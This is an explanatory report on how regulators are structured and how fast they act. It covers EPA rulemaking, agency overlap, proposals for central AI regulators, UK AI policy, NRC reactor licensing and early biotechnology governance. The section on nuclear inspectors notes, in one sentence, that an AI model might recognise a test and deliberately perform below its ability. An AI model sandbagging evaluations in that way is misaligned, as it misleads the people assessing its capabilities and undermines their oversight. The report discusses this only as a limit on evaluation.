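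Another panel of the same court had ruled against EPA on that question two months earlier, in a case about the solvent methylene chloride. In 2020 EPA had assessed 53 uses of the solvent one by one and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk. The next administration scrapped that assessment, judged the chemical as a whole and issued a broad rule in 2024. The court struck down the new assessment and the rule. According to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*, the decision could disrupt chemical regulation as much as the 1991 asbestos ruling did. A narrower rule from 2019, on paint removers for consumers, had survived a challenge in a different court. EPA lost time by changing its method between administrations, and its attempt to cover more uses at once left less protection in force.

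### Emergency rules

An agency can skip the draft if it has "good cause" to find that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and accepts comments afterwards. Agencies use this exception in emergencies, but also when a statutory deadline is close or when a rule only repeats what Congress has already decided.

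GAO (2012) found that agencies had published no draft for about 35% of major rules issued from 2003 to 2010. Its 2026 study found 128 such rules among the 1,177 major rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025, or about 11%, but it counted only interim final rules and "direct final" rules, which take effect unless somebody objects. The lower figure therefore doesn't establish that agencies now skip the draft less often. The 2026 study also shows a surge during the pandemic, when agencies issued 55 expedited major rules in response to Covid. In other years they issued between two and ten.

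Skipping the draft saves time, but GAO (1998) noted that it limits the public's influence and can exempt a rule from analysis of its effects on small businesses. Inviting comments after a rule is issued is a partial remedy, and agencies did so for 99% of the interim final rules in GAO's newer study. But an agency has little reason to revisit a rule already in force, and McGarity warns that interim rules tend to become permanent.

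Many of the quick pandemic rules provided benefits. Thirty of them, for example, implemented forgivable loans to help small businesses pay their staff. Imposing new duties quickly is much harder. OSHA can issue emergency standards for urgent workplace dangers, but as of 2012 it had not done so since 1983 because it struggled to assemble the evidence the statute requires, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (2012).

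In November 2021 OSHA used this power to order employers with at least 100 workers to require either Covid vaccination or regular testing and masks. The Supreme Court stayed the order in January 2022, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*. The majority thought the challengers were likely to win because Congress had authorised OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, not public health in general. Skipping the comment period had saved OSHA months, but the rule still had to fall within the agency's legal authority. An agency using emergency powers against a catastrophe that had never happened would also need a law that clearly covered the danger.

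## Is one central regulator faster than several?

EPA wrote its asbestos ban alone, but many problems fall to several agencies at once. The average American law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, count fifteen federal agencies with a role in food safety. The time saved by putting one body in charge depends on how the separate agencies combine their decisions.

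### Five agencies and three decision rules

Suppose five agencies each have a say over a new product, and each takes six months on average to decide. They decide independently, and their decision times follow an exponential distribution, so an agency's chance of finishing in the next week is the same however long it has already taken. Many decisions then come quickly, but about 14% take more than a year.

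If any one agency may act alone, the public waits only for the fastest. With five agencies, the first finishes after an average of 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 months.

If all five agencies must agree and they work at the same time, the public waits for the slowest. The first agency finishes after an average of 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 months, the second follows 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 months later, and the remaining three take a further 2, 3 and 6 months, for a total of 13.7 months. If each agency starts only when the previous one has finished, the average total is 5 × 6 = 30 months.

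A single regulator that decides in six months would therefore be faster than five agencies that must all agree, but slower than five that can each act alone. The table shows these waits in months and how they change under different assumptions.

| Decision rule | Times vary, averaging 6 months | Every agency takes exactly 6 months | Times vary, but one agency averages 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
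| Any one may act alone | 1.2 | 6 | 1.4 |
| All must agree, working at the same time | 13.7 | 6 | 27.3 |
| All must agree, working one after another | 30 | 30 | 48 |

The rule affects the average wait more than the number of agencies does. Going from two agencies to five changes the wait by a factor of 2.5 at most, while changing the rule for five agencies can change it by a factor of 25.

Real agencies' decision times vary less than the exponential distribution implies, because even a simple decision takes some minimum time. They are also not fully independent, since agencies waiting for the same laboratory study will tend to finish together. This moves both the 1.2 and the 13.7 months closer to six. Agencies working in sequence may need less than 30 months if the later ones reuse the earlier ones' analysis.

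The 1.2-month figure is the least realistic, because it depends on all five agencies starting at once and the first to finish choosing to act. When several agencies could deal with a problem, each may leave it to the others, so that none ever acts. The risk is higher if the harm is diffuse and no organised victims are pressing any of them.

The effect of a rule also depends on what the agencies are deciding. If all five must agree before a product goes on sale, any one of them can keep a dangerous product off the market, but safe products also face long waits. If a harmful product is already on sale, requiring all five to agree to a ban prolongs the harm.

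Permitting for American power lines is a real example of agencies working in sequence. A line across federal land may need approval from several agencies, any of which can block it. Freeman and Rossi explain that long delays led Congress to put the Department of Energy in charge of coordinating permits in 2005. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but it had little effect, and applicants still went from one agency to the next. In 2009 the nine agreed on a joint review with clear deadlines and a single shared record. On the assumptions of the five-agency example, nine agencies would take 54 months in sequence and about 17 months together, without being merged. But courts generally cannot enforce such agreements, and an agency that objects to one can block it by refusing to cooperate.

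### Overlap and coordination

Merging agencies can also remove a safeguard. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau criticised reformers who treated every overlap between agencies as waste. Engineers duplicate important parts so a system keeps working when one fails. Landau thought governments needed the same protection, because any single agency will sometimes fail.

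If five agencies each have a 20% chance of overlooking a danger, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is about 1 in 3,000. This protection is most valuable against frontier risks, where one oversight could cause irreversible harm. But agencies that rely on the same company's safety data may all miss the same flaw. Overlap also makes false alarms more likely. If each agency has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless product, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 23%, which may not be justified when the harm being prevented is small.

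Freeman and Rossi find "redundancy" misleading because agencies with overlapping powers often have different skills and legal tools. They prefer "shared regulatory space", which covers quite different arrangements. For example, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce competition law, while the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Agriculture set safety standards for different foods. Wildlife officials and border guards have unrelated missions but must cooperate on the same land.

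The usual recommendation is to coordinate agencies rather than merge them, because a merger may only move a dispute inside one organisation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress combined more than forty agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, but arguments over who handled drug trafficking continued. A merged regulator in which five departments must approve every decision will be about as slow as five separate agencies that must all agree.

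Coordination can also improve decisions. EPA regulates car emissions, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates fuel economy. When they wrote a joint rule, they formed shared technical teams and pooled their data, and the highway agency revised its model using EPA's research. Coordination like this takes staff time at the start and saves time later only if it prevents conflicts. Joint rules are also uncommon, making up just 3.9% of federal rules in 2010.

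Governments can decide how much agencies' powers overlap separately from how much the agencies coordinate. Two agencies may have the same powers and never consult each other, or have separate powers and plan everything together. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, think people often miss this distinction.

### Lessons from international bodies

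In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of treaties on trade, the environment and other subjects to ask whether the world needs a central AI organisation. They weigh six considerations, some of which apply to national regulators better than others. A legislature can create a regulator and compel companies to obey it, while an international body needs countries to consent.

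A central body has more political power. Governments negotiating environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization, but no environmental body has similar authority over the many environmental treaties. From 1987 the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a fix. National agencies can also work against each other, so this argument for centralisation applies to them too.

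The argument from efficiency and participation carries over even better. Separate regulators must each hire scarce AI specialists, and anyone who wants a say has to follow every regulator. A large company can send a lawyer to five consultations, but a small charity may manage only one. Centralisation may therefore help the victims of diffuse harms, who are already hard to organise.

Slowness and brittleness are arguments against centralisation. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks took more than eleven times as long with less than seven times as many parties, but they also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO, so the extra parties cannot explain the whole delay.

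These figures measure how long governments take to agree on rules, which is closer to the "all must agree" rows of the table than to the speed of a central regulator. They suggest that setting up an international body could take a long time, but they don't show how quickly it would decide cases once running.

National governments face a milder version of the set-up problem. Freeman and Rossi say Congress can rarely merge agencies because officials, interest groups and its own committees defend the existing arrangement. They think creating the Department of Homeland Security was possible only because of the sense of emergency. A new regulator must also hire staff and write its first rules. If this takes three years, the regulator cannot help with a danger that appears in the first year, however quickly it makes decisions later. Existing agencies therefore need to keep their powers until the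 new regulator is ready.

Once a central body is running, it may decide cases quickly but still be slow to adapt. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its own procedures in the 1990s. Cihon and colleagues add that a single body gives lobbyists a single target, and that its failure would affect every issue it handles. They blame this brittleness more on poor design than on centralisation itself, and suggest remedies such as periodic renegotiation and expiry dates for rules, both of which a national legislature could use.

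The trade-off between how many parties join an agreement and how much it requires of them matters much less within a country than between countries. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A company can lobby against a national law or threaten to leave, but it cannot opt out of the law while staying in the market.

Forum shopping means choosing whichever body is likely to give the most favourable answer. It can break a deadlock, as when campaigners for a ban on landmines won a treaty by moving to a new forum. It can also weaken protection. Rich countries resisted discussing intellectual property in a UN trade body and moved the subject to bodies that suited them better. Something similar can happen within a country. Freeman and Rossi repeat reports that, before the 2008 financial crisis, American financial firms approached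 sympathetic regulators to counteract stricter ones.

On policy coordination, Cihon and colleagues say a central body can prevent contradictions, while separate bodies can try different approaches and learn from each other. Separate trade agreements did eventually come together in the WTO, but this took decades, which would be a long time to wait for coordinated AI rules.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but that a badly designed one that nobody can replace may be worse than fragmentation. Their historical examples show that these trade-offs exist, but the cases differ in too many other ways to show how often centralisation turns out better.

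### The case against a central AI regulator

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a central government regulator for AI and prefers competing private bodies that the government would authorise. Some of Ball's objections concern who would influence the regulator. AI companies know far more about their own systems than officials do, so officials may come to depend on the companies' judgement. AI also threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could all lobby a central regulator for restrictions, such as requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work.

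A central regulator gives lobbyists a single place to focus, but having several agencies is safer from lobbying only under some decision rules. If five agencies must all agree to a new restriction, an industry can block it by winning over one of them, whereas it has to win over all five if any one may act alone. The risk of lobbying by professions also depends heavily on the regulator's mandate. A body that deals only with catastrophic risks would have little power to protect lawyers from competition.

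Ball's practical objections are that governments adopt new technology slowly and often underfund their agencies. The American office that enforces export controls on AI chips, for example, has bipartisan support but too little money and outdated computer systems. These problems are a good reason to doubt that creating a regulator will be enough, but a weaker reason to prefer several government agencies, since each would need its own experts and equipment. Ball also acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable staff.

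Trust is a harder problem. AI companies may need to share sensitive information about dangers and safeguards, and Ball expects them to share less with a regulator that might use it against them. Governments could have one body test models and another enforce the law. Companies might still worry that the tester would pass on what it learned, but a regulator that depends entirely on their goodwill cannot act when they refuse to cooperate.

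### The United Kingdom's sector-by-sector approach

The United Kingdom has no single AI regulator. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* traces the approach to a March 2023 government policy paper, which asked existing regulators to supervise AI in their own sectors. RPC's *Part 1* explains that the regulators interpret five shared principles. The European Union, by contrast, gave its central AI Office a leading role in supervising general-purpose AI models.

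The British approach of using several regulators has advantages for diffuse harms. A biased hiring program may break both data protection and equality law, and either regulator can act without the other's permission. Officials who already understand an industry also need less time to judge how AI is changing it. But a problem may be no regulator's responsibility, or may fall to one that lacks the means to deal with it. A witness told the UK Parliament that education regulators had no explicit responsibility for technology in schools, and that regulators generally lacked the resources and powers to deal with AI.

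Sector regulators are poorly suited to frontier risks, because a general-purpose model belongs to no particular sector. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests advanced models but is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute relies on voluntary cooperation. The institute has no guaranteed access to models before release and cannot force a company to act when the two disagree about safety. In terms of the five-agency example, no agency can stop a dangerous model.

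Opinion in Parliament has moved towards more central authority. In May 2024 an earlier Commons committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, endorsed the sectoral approach in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. The November 2026 report instead calls for a separate regulator with legal powers. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or ban a model's release.

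Ministers have not agreed to this. RPC reports that they planned to publish a bill on the most advanced models in late 2024 but delayed it. The legislative programme of May 2026 contained no plans for further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson conceded in September that existing rules might not always be sufficient. In October, Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* described the government as rejecting a proposal for a single cybersecurity regulator.

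The government has, however, sought central powers without creating a central regulator. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the government proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Adding powers to a bill already before Parliament could be much faster than setting up a new body. It would also give wide discretion to ministers, who lack an independent regulator's distance from politics.

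On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on safeguards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government now wants that agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation at home. It hopes to secure the agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

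The G20 has about as many members as the 1947 tariff talks had, so agreement within a year is conceivable. But Cihon and colleagues warn that talks on new technologies are especially difficult when a few countries have much more at stake than the rest, as the United States and China do in AI. Britain would be delaying its own law for talks in which the largest AI powers can hold out for weaker terms. Parliament could create a regulator without their consent, although that regulator might struggle to enforce its decisions against developers based abroad.

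## What does nuclear regulation show about strict approval by a single agency?

No British regulator can stop a dangerous AI model. At the other extreme, nobody in the United States may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without permission from a single federal agency.

### One agency with two jobs

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed civilian nuclear plants in the United States. Congress had told the AEC in 1954 to both encourage civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. The agency also worked on nuclear weapons.

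The two duties conflicted in 1956 over Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned near Detroit. The AEC's chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although the safety review was unfinished. The AEC then granted the construction permit, even though its expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history from a non-profit that supports new nuclear plants, reports that two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, without releasing radiation.

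The AEC was slow to license reactors even though it also promoted the industry. In the 1960s its licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. A federal appeals court then required a full environmental analysis for every licensing decision, which added about two years to pending cases.

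Utilities therefore thought the AEC was too slow, while its critics thought its rules were too weak. By 1974 both camps wanted separate agencies for promotion and safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) own history. President Gerald Ford signed the law splitting the AEC on 11 October 1974, and the two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The promotional work eventually passed to the Department of Energy. The NRC took over safety, so a single agency still decided whether a reactor could go ahead.

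### How the NRC licenses a reactor

NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the traditional route, which has two stages. To get a construction permit, an application goes through these steps:

1. The company files a safety analysis covering the design, the site and how the plant would cope with various accidents, along with an environmental assessment.
2. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review, then compare it with the agency's rules and study its environmental effects.
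3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which is independent of the staff, gives the commissioners its own opinion.
4. The NRC holds a hearing, which the law requires even if nobody objects. Opponents can ask to take part.
5. The five commissioners decide whether to allow construction.

The company must later file a final safety analysis of the finished design, and the staff and the committee review the plant again before the NRC allows it to operate. So a company could spend billions on a plant and then have to alter it. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which allows a company to build a plant and then operate it if the finished plant passes specified tests.

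Four projects show how long the NRC takes from application to decision.

| Project | Application | Decision | Time | What the NRC allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | March 2008 | February 2012 | About 46 months | Construction and operation |
| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | March 2024 | March 2026 | About 24 months | Construction only |
| Long Mott, Texas | March 2025 | November 2026 | About 20 months | Construction only |
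| Clinch River, Tennessee | May 2025 | September 2026 | About 16 months | Construction only |

The NRC usually quotes shorter times because it starts counting when it accepts an application. By its count, the Clinch River review took 14 months, four months less than scheduled, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The project also had a head start because the NRC had already approved its site. All three recent projects still need operating licences, so they are not yet comparable with Vogtle. A fairer comparison is with the construction permits of 1966, which took 13 months on average.

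Vogtle's licence was slow largely because the reactor design was still under review. The NRC first approved the design in 2006 after about four years, but amending it, partly to meet a new rule on aircraft impacts, took until December 2011 (Finan, 2025, *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*). Builders then found that they needed 180 design changes, most of them small, and the combined licence required each one to go through the NRC's amendment process. Settling everything in advance protects an owner from late demands by the regulator, but it works badly for a first-of-a-kind plant whose builders are still learning.

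### After Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 was the new agency's first serious test. President Jimmy Carter appointed an expert commission, and its Kemeny Report criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety. Although Congress had split up the AEC four years earlier, the report found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top".

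The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980 and focused on plants already running. It tightened training requirements, stationed two resident inspectors at every plant and set up an office to study operating data. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978.

More enforcement was not always better. In a 1981 survey, operators complained that constant new orders and reports distracted them from running their plants safely. In a 1994 study that utilities paid for, 41% of surveyed plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. But in 1997 congressional auditors criticised the agency for tolerating declining performance at some plants. The next year, a senator threatened to cut its budget by a third. In 2000 the NRC adopted a system that grades problems by their importance to safety. Both the industry and a prominent former critic praised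 the system.

After the accident, the industry also created its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which utilities examine one another's plants. Each utility has a stake in the others' safety because an accident at one company's reactor can turn the public against all of them. Plants went from producing just over 60% of their maximum output in the 1980s to more than 90% by 2000. But the NRC was inspecting more closely over the same period, and utilities earn more from plants that rarely stop, so the improvement cannot be credited to peer pressure alone. Output also measures reliability, which is only indirect evidence of safety.

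INPO still has influence. In March 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, promised to use INPO's principles on organisational culture to improve the NRC, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

### The push for speed

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The act cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay, made it easier for the NRC to hire, and required a new mission statement committing the agency not to unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

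President Donald Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. It directs the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12, and enforces these deadlines by limiting the fees the agency can collect (Power Magazine, 2026, *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify*). The order also gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

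The new rules did little to speed up the permits. Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026) points out that TerraPower, the developer of Kemmerer 1, got its permit under the existing rules and had spent years in talks with NRC staff before applying. Finan, writing for a group that favours nuclear power, attributes much of the gain to the NRC running reviews at the same time instead of one after another. For Kemmerer, the NRC first allowed nine months between a nearly final safety evaluation and the final one, then cut this to four months. For Clinch River, it planned for one month. Working in sequence can therefore cause delays within a single agency as well as between agencies, and managers can reduce these delays without changing the safety standard.

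The rule changes came mostly in 2026, from more than two dozen separate projects:

- Since May, developers whose reactors and sites meet set conditions can rely on general findings for 100 of 119 environmental issues, according to National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026).
- In October the NRC let applicants reuse test data from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments had sponsored.
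- In November it set limits of 18, 12 or 6 months for contested hearings, which had often taken years. Hearings can now begin before the staff finish their review (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*).

The largest change is unfinished. In July the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of its main licensing rules, and Nieh expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. That would miss the president's deadline but would still be very fast for a contested rule of this size.

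### Safety and independence

None of the three plants has been built, so none has an operating record. It is therefore too early to know whether the Long Mott permit proves, as Nieh says, that the NRC can carry out rigorous reviews on a predictable timetable (World Nuclear News, 2026, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*).

The more immediate concern is staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC was meeting its targets because it was reviewing applications roughly one at a time, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. Reviewing several at once, for different technologies, would be harder. Crowell also said that the agency had lost its most experienced people, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Douglas Weaver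 replied that the NRC was changing how it licensed reactors, not simply asking fewer people to do the old work faster. Both could be right, but the AEC's experience supports Crowell. Its waits grew in the 1960s because applications increased much faster than staff.

Deadlines can also distort what an agency reports. Longstreth and colleagues warn that understaffed agencies facing short time limits have delayed the date when the limit starts to run.

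The NRC is reducing the role of the advisory committee that had doubts about Fermi 1. A rule published on 17 November would end the committee's routine reviews of licence renewals and its right to a reply within 90 days when it recommends new rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee's chairman supports the change, and there is a good case for not having experts review familiar designs. But the committee would lose some of its power to raise problems that nobody had asked it about.

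Oregon's energy department and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, criticised the October rule on test data. Opponents feared that the NRC would rely on agencies that want the reactors built, using data that might be partly secret. The NRC answered that it would still judge every application itself. Some commenters also feared lower safety standards, and the NRC added wording to confirm that the rule leaves those standards unchanged (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule*). The rule makes the NRC more dependent on evidence from agencies that promote nuclear power, but it is not a return to the AEC, because the NRC can still refuse a licence.

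Political control has also tightened. Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson and placed the NRC's draft rules under White House review. The NRC can therefore no longer show the public early drafts, and Longstreth and colleagues note that people now get only 30 days to comment on a formal proposal. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who supports nuclear power, worries that such interference will lose the industry public trust. Senator Shelley Moore Capito thinks the president's order complements the ADVANCE Act by setting clear deadlines. Nieh says the NRC remains independent, but has defined its success as "shovels in the ground", which is close to the attitude the Kemeny Report criticised.

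### Did strict licensing do more harm than good?

An agency that considers only reactor safety has no reason to count the people who die from coal smoke because a reactor was never built. Executive Order 14300 accuses the NRC of ignoring the risks of other energy sources. Judged by deaths alone, this complaint could be justified even if licensing blocked only a modest number of reactors.

Suppose strict licensing had blocked enough reactors to replace a tenth of American coal-fired electricity. Coal caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010, so if deaths fall in proportion to coal use, those reactors would have prevented about 1,320 deaths that year. Chernobyl's estimated toll is about 4,000, so licensing would have had to prevent an accident of that size about every three years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. If it had blocked only enough reactors to replace 1% of coal power, it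 would have had to prevent one about every 30 years.

The calculation leaves out evacuations and contaminated land, which would strengthen the case for strictness, and coal's effect on the climate, which would weaken it. But the result depends most on how many reactors licensing prevented, which nobody can determine from the historical record.

The first reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania went from construction permit to operating licence in six years, from 1970 to 1976. The second took thirteen, from 1974 to 1987. New safety rules after the Three Mile Island accident are one likely reason, but electricity demand was also growing more slowly, labour cost more and utilities had trouble raising money. Orders for new reactors had largely stopped before the accident.

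The next wave of projects is stronger evidence against blaming licensing alone. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. Then a recession held down demand, cheap shale gas undercut nuclear power, and the 2011 Fukushima accident revived public fears. The NRC licensed two reactors at Vogtle and two of the same design at V.C. Summer in South Carolina within weeks of each other in 2012. Only the Vogtle pair was finished, late and at great expense. Supply chains had shrunk and skilled workers were scarce, and a faster permit would not have solved either problem.

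The 2026 permits support the same conclusion. Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, has not decided whether to build it. Clinch River's owner has not announced a construction date and is still negotiating who will pay. Cheaper and quicker licensing might have made some past projects worthwhile, but it could not have made most of them competitive with cheap gas.

Strict licensing also combines requirements that make reactors safer with procedures that may not. At Three Mile Island the core partly melted, but the plant's layers of protection kept in almost all the radiation, so requiring such layers is valuable. But Finan cites an Idaho National Laboratory analysis which found that mandatory hearings typically delayed licences by about six months for little benefit. Changing requirements during construction can cost more than either. In the 1970s, new rules on emergency cooling forced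 lengthy redesigns at several plants and led one to close. Changing rules quickly therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits when plants take years to build, since each improvement to the rules can mean tearing out finished work.

The strongest version of the claim, that licensing caused more deaths than it prevented, is plausible but unproven. There is much better evidence that the NRC could have removed some delays without making reactors less safe, and that a government that judges reactors without comparing them to the alternatives will tend to undervalue them.

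### What nuclear inspectors can measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can count the centrifuges that enrich uranium, measure how enriched the uranium is, and find traces of material that a government has tried to hide. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that an AI inspector has no equivalent way to check a model's capabilities. A test can show that a model is able to help build a weapon, but if the model does not help during the test, that does not prove it can't. The tester may have prompted the model poorly, or the model may have recognised the test and performed below its ability.

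Inspectors overseeing AI could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use to help establish who can train a very large model, much as centrifuges show who can enrich uranium. But two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in what they can do, whereas enriched uranium has the same properties whoever holds it. Developers can also copy a finished model to another country without moving any hardware.

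The IAEA has good measurements but no power to stop anyone. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, which any member can do on 90 days' notice, and the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations only in June 2025, years after the violations. The NRC, by contrast, can withhold a licence. An AI regulator with that power could also refuse approval, but when it approved something, it would have much weaker grounds for confidence than either nuclear agency has.

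## What does biotechnology show about self-restraint, deadlines and scattered authority?

Unlike commercial nuclear power, genetic engineering began without a licensing agency, and the scientists doing the work were the first to restrict it.

### A pause that scientists chose

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces a first safety conference, held in 1973, to this plan.

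In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to pause two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that copies itself.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. Individual scientists organised the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The participants agreed that most work could resume if researchers planned containment into each experiment and matched it to the estimated risk. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* credits both principles to the meeting. A low-risk experiment might need only an ordinary laboratory bench, while a riskier one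 might need a sealed room and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. By comparison, the EPA's toxic air pollution rules took about five and a half years on average.

NIH's guidelines were strict at first, and the agency began loosening them in December 1978. Experiments published the next year supported the change. Researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The experiments covered only one virus, but they tested the feared mechanism directly, which is better evidence than a few years without an accident. By the early 1980s most routine experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care.

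### Why it was quick, and what it left out

Only a small number of laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and their leaders knew one another. The European Molecular Biology Organization advised many of the European laboratories and helped to shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025). A researcher who ignored the pause would probably have been found out. Researchers also gave up little by pausing, because the pause delayed experiments by only months and nobody yet had a product to lose.

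NIH could make the guidelines a condition of its grants, and later revise them, without writing a regulation or waiting for Congress. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, since NIH could correct its early caution as it learned more.

The same method left out anyone who didn't take NIH's money. Private firms could choose whether to follow the guidelines. Genentech, the first well-known genetic engineering company, opened in 1976, but commercial interest predated Asilomar. In November 1974 Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on gene cloning that named Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer as its inventors. Both had signed the letter calling for a pause. Yi finds that their cloning work sharpened the tension between safety and commerce, though the patent application doesn't show that they were insincere.

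The public had little say either. Asilomar's organisers invited lawyers and journalists but kept the discussion to laboratory hazards, setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, which many people cared about more. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how Americans often saw recombinant DNA as the start of the human engineering that writers had imagined in the 1960s.

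The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, was not satisfied with NIH's guidelines. In July 1976 it asked local universities to hold off on the riskier experiments, then appointed a board of residents to study them. The board recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, which the city made law in February 1977. Consulting the public took about seven months and led to rules not very different from the scientists' own. One city is not much evidence, but it suggests that Asilomar's organisers could have included more people without losing much time.

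NIH is replacing the guidelines. It announced the project in September 2025, held six regional listening sessions and published a draft in August 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biohazards, not only recombinant DNA, and reduce the requirements for low-risk work. The comment period closed on 19 October.

### Three agencies and no new law

By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to sell engineered crops, microbes and medicines, which NIH's grant conditions could not govern. In June 1986, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It was based on the view that an engineered product should be subject to the same laws as any other product with the same use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore regulated food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture organisms that might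 harm plants, and EPA pesticides and many industrial microbes.

The framework avoided the wait for a new statute and a new agency, but the existing agencies still had to adapt their rules. The Department of Agriculture did so within a year. EPA finished its rule on industrial microbes in 1997 and its rule on plants engineered to produce their own pesticides in 2001. In the meantime, it regulated those plants under its older powers, and by 1995 it was approving them case by case. Using existing agencies got regulation started quickly but left developers without settled rules for up to 15 years.

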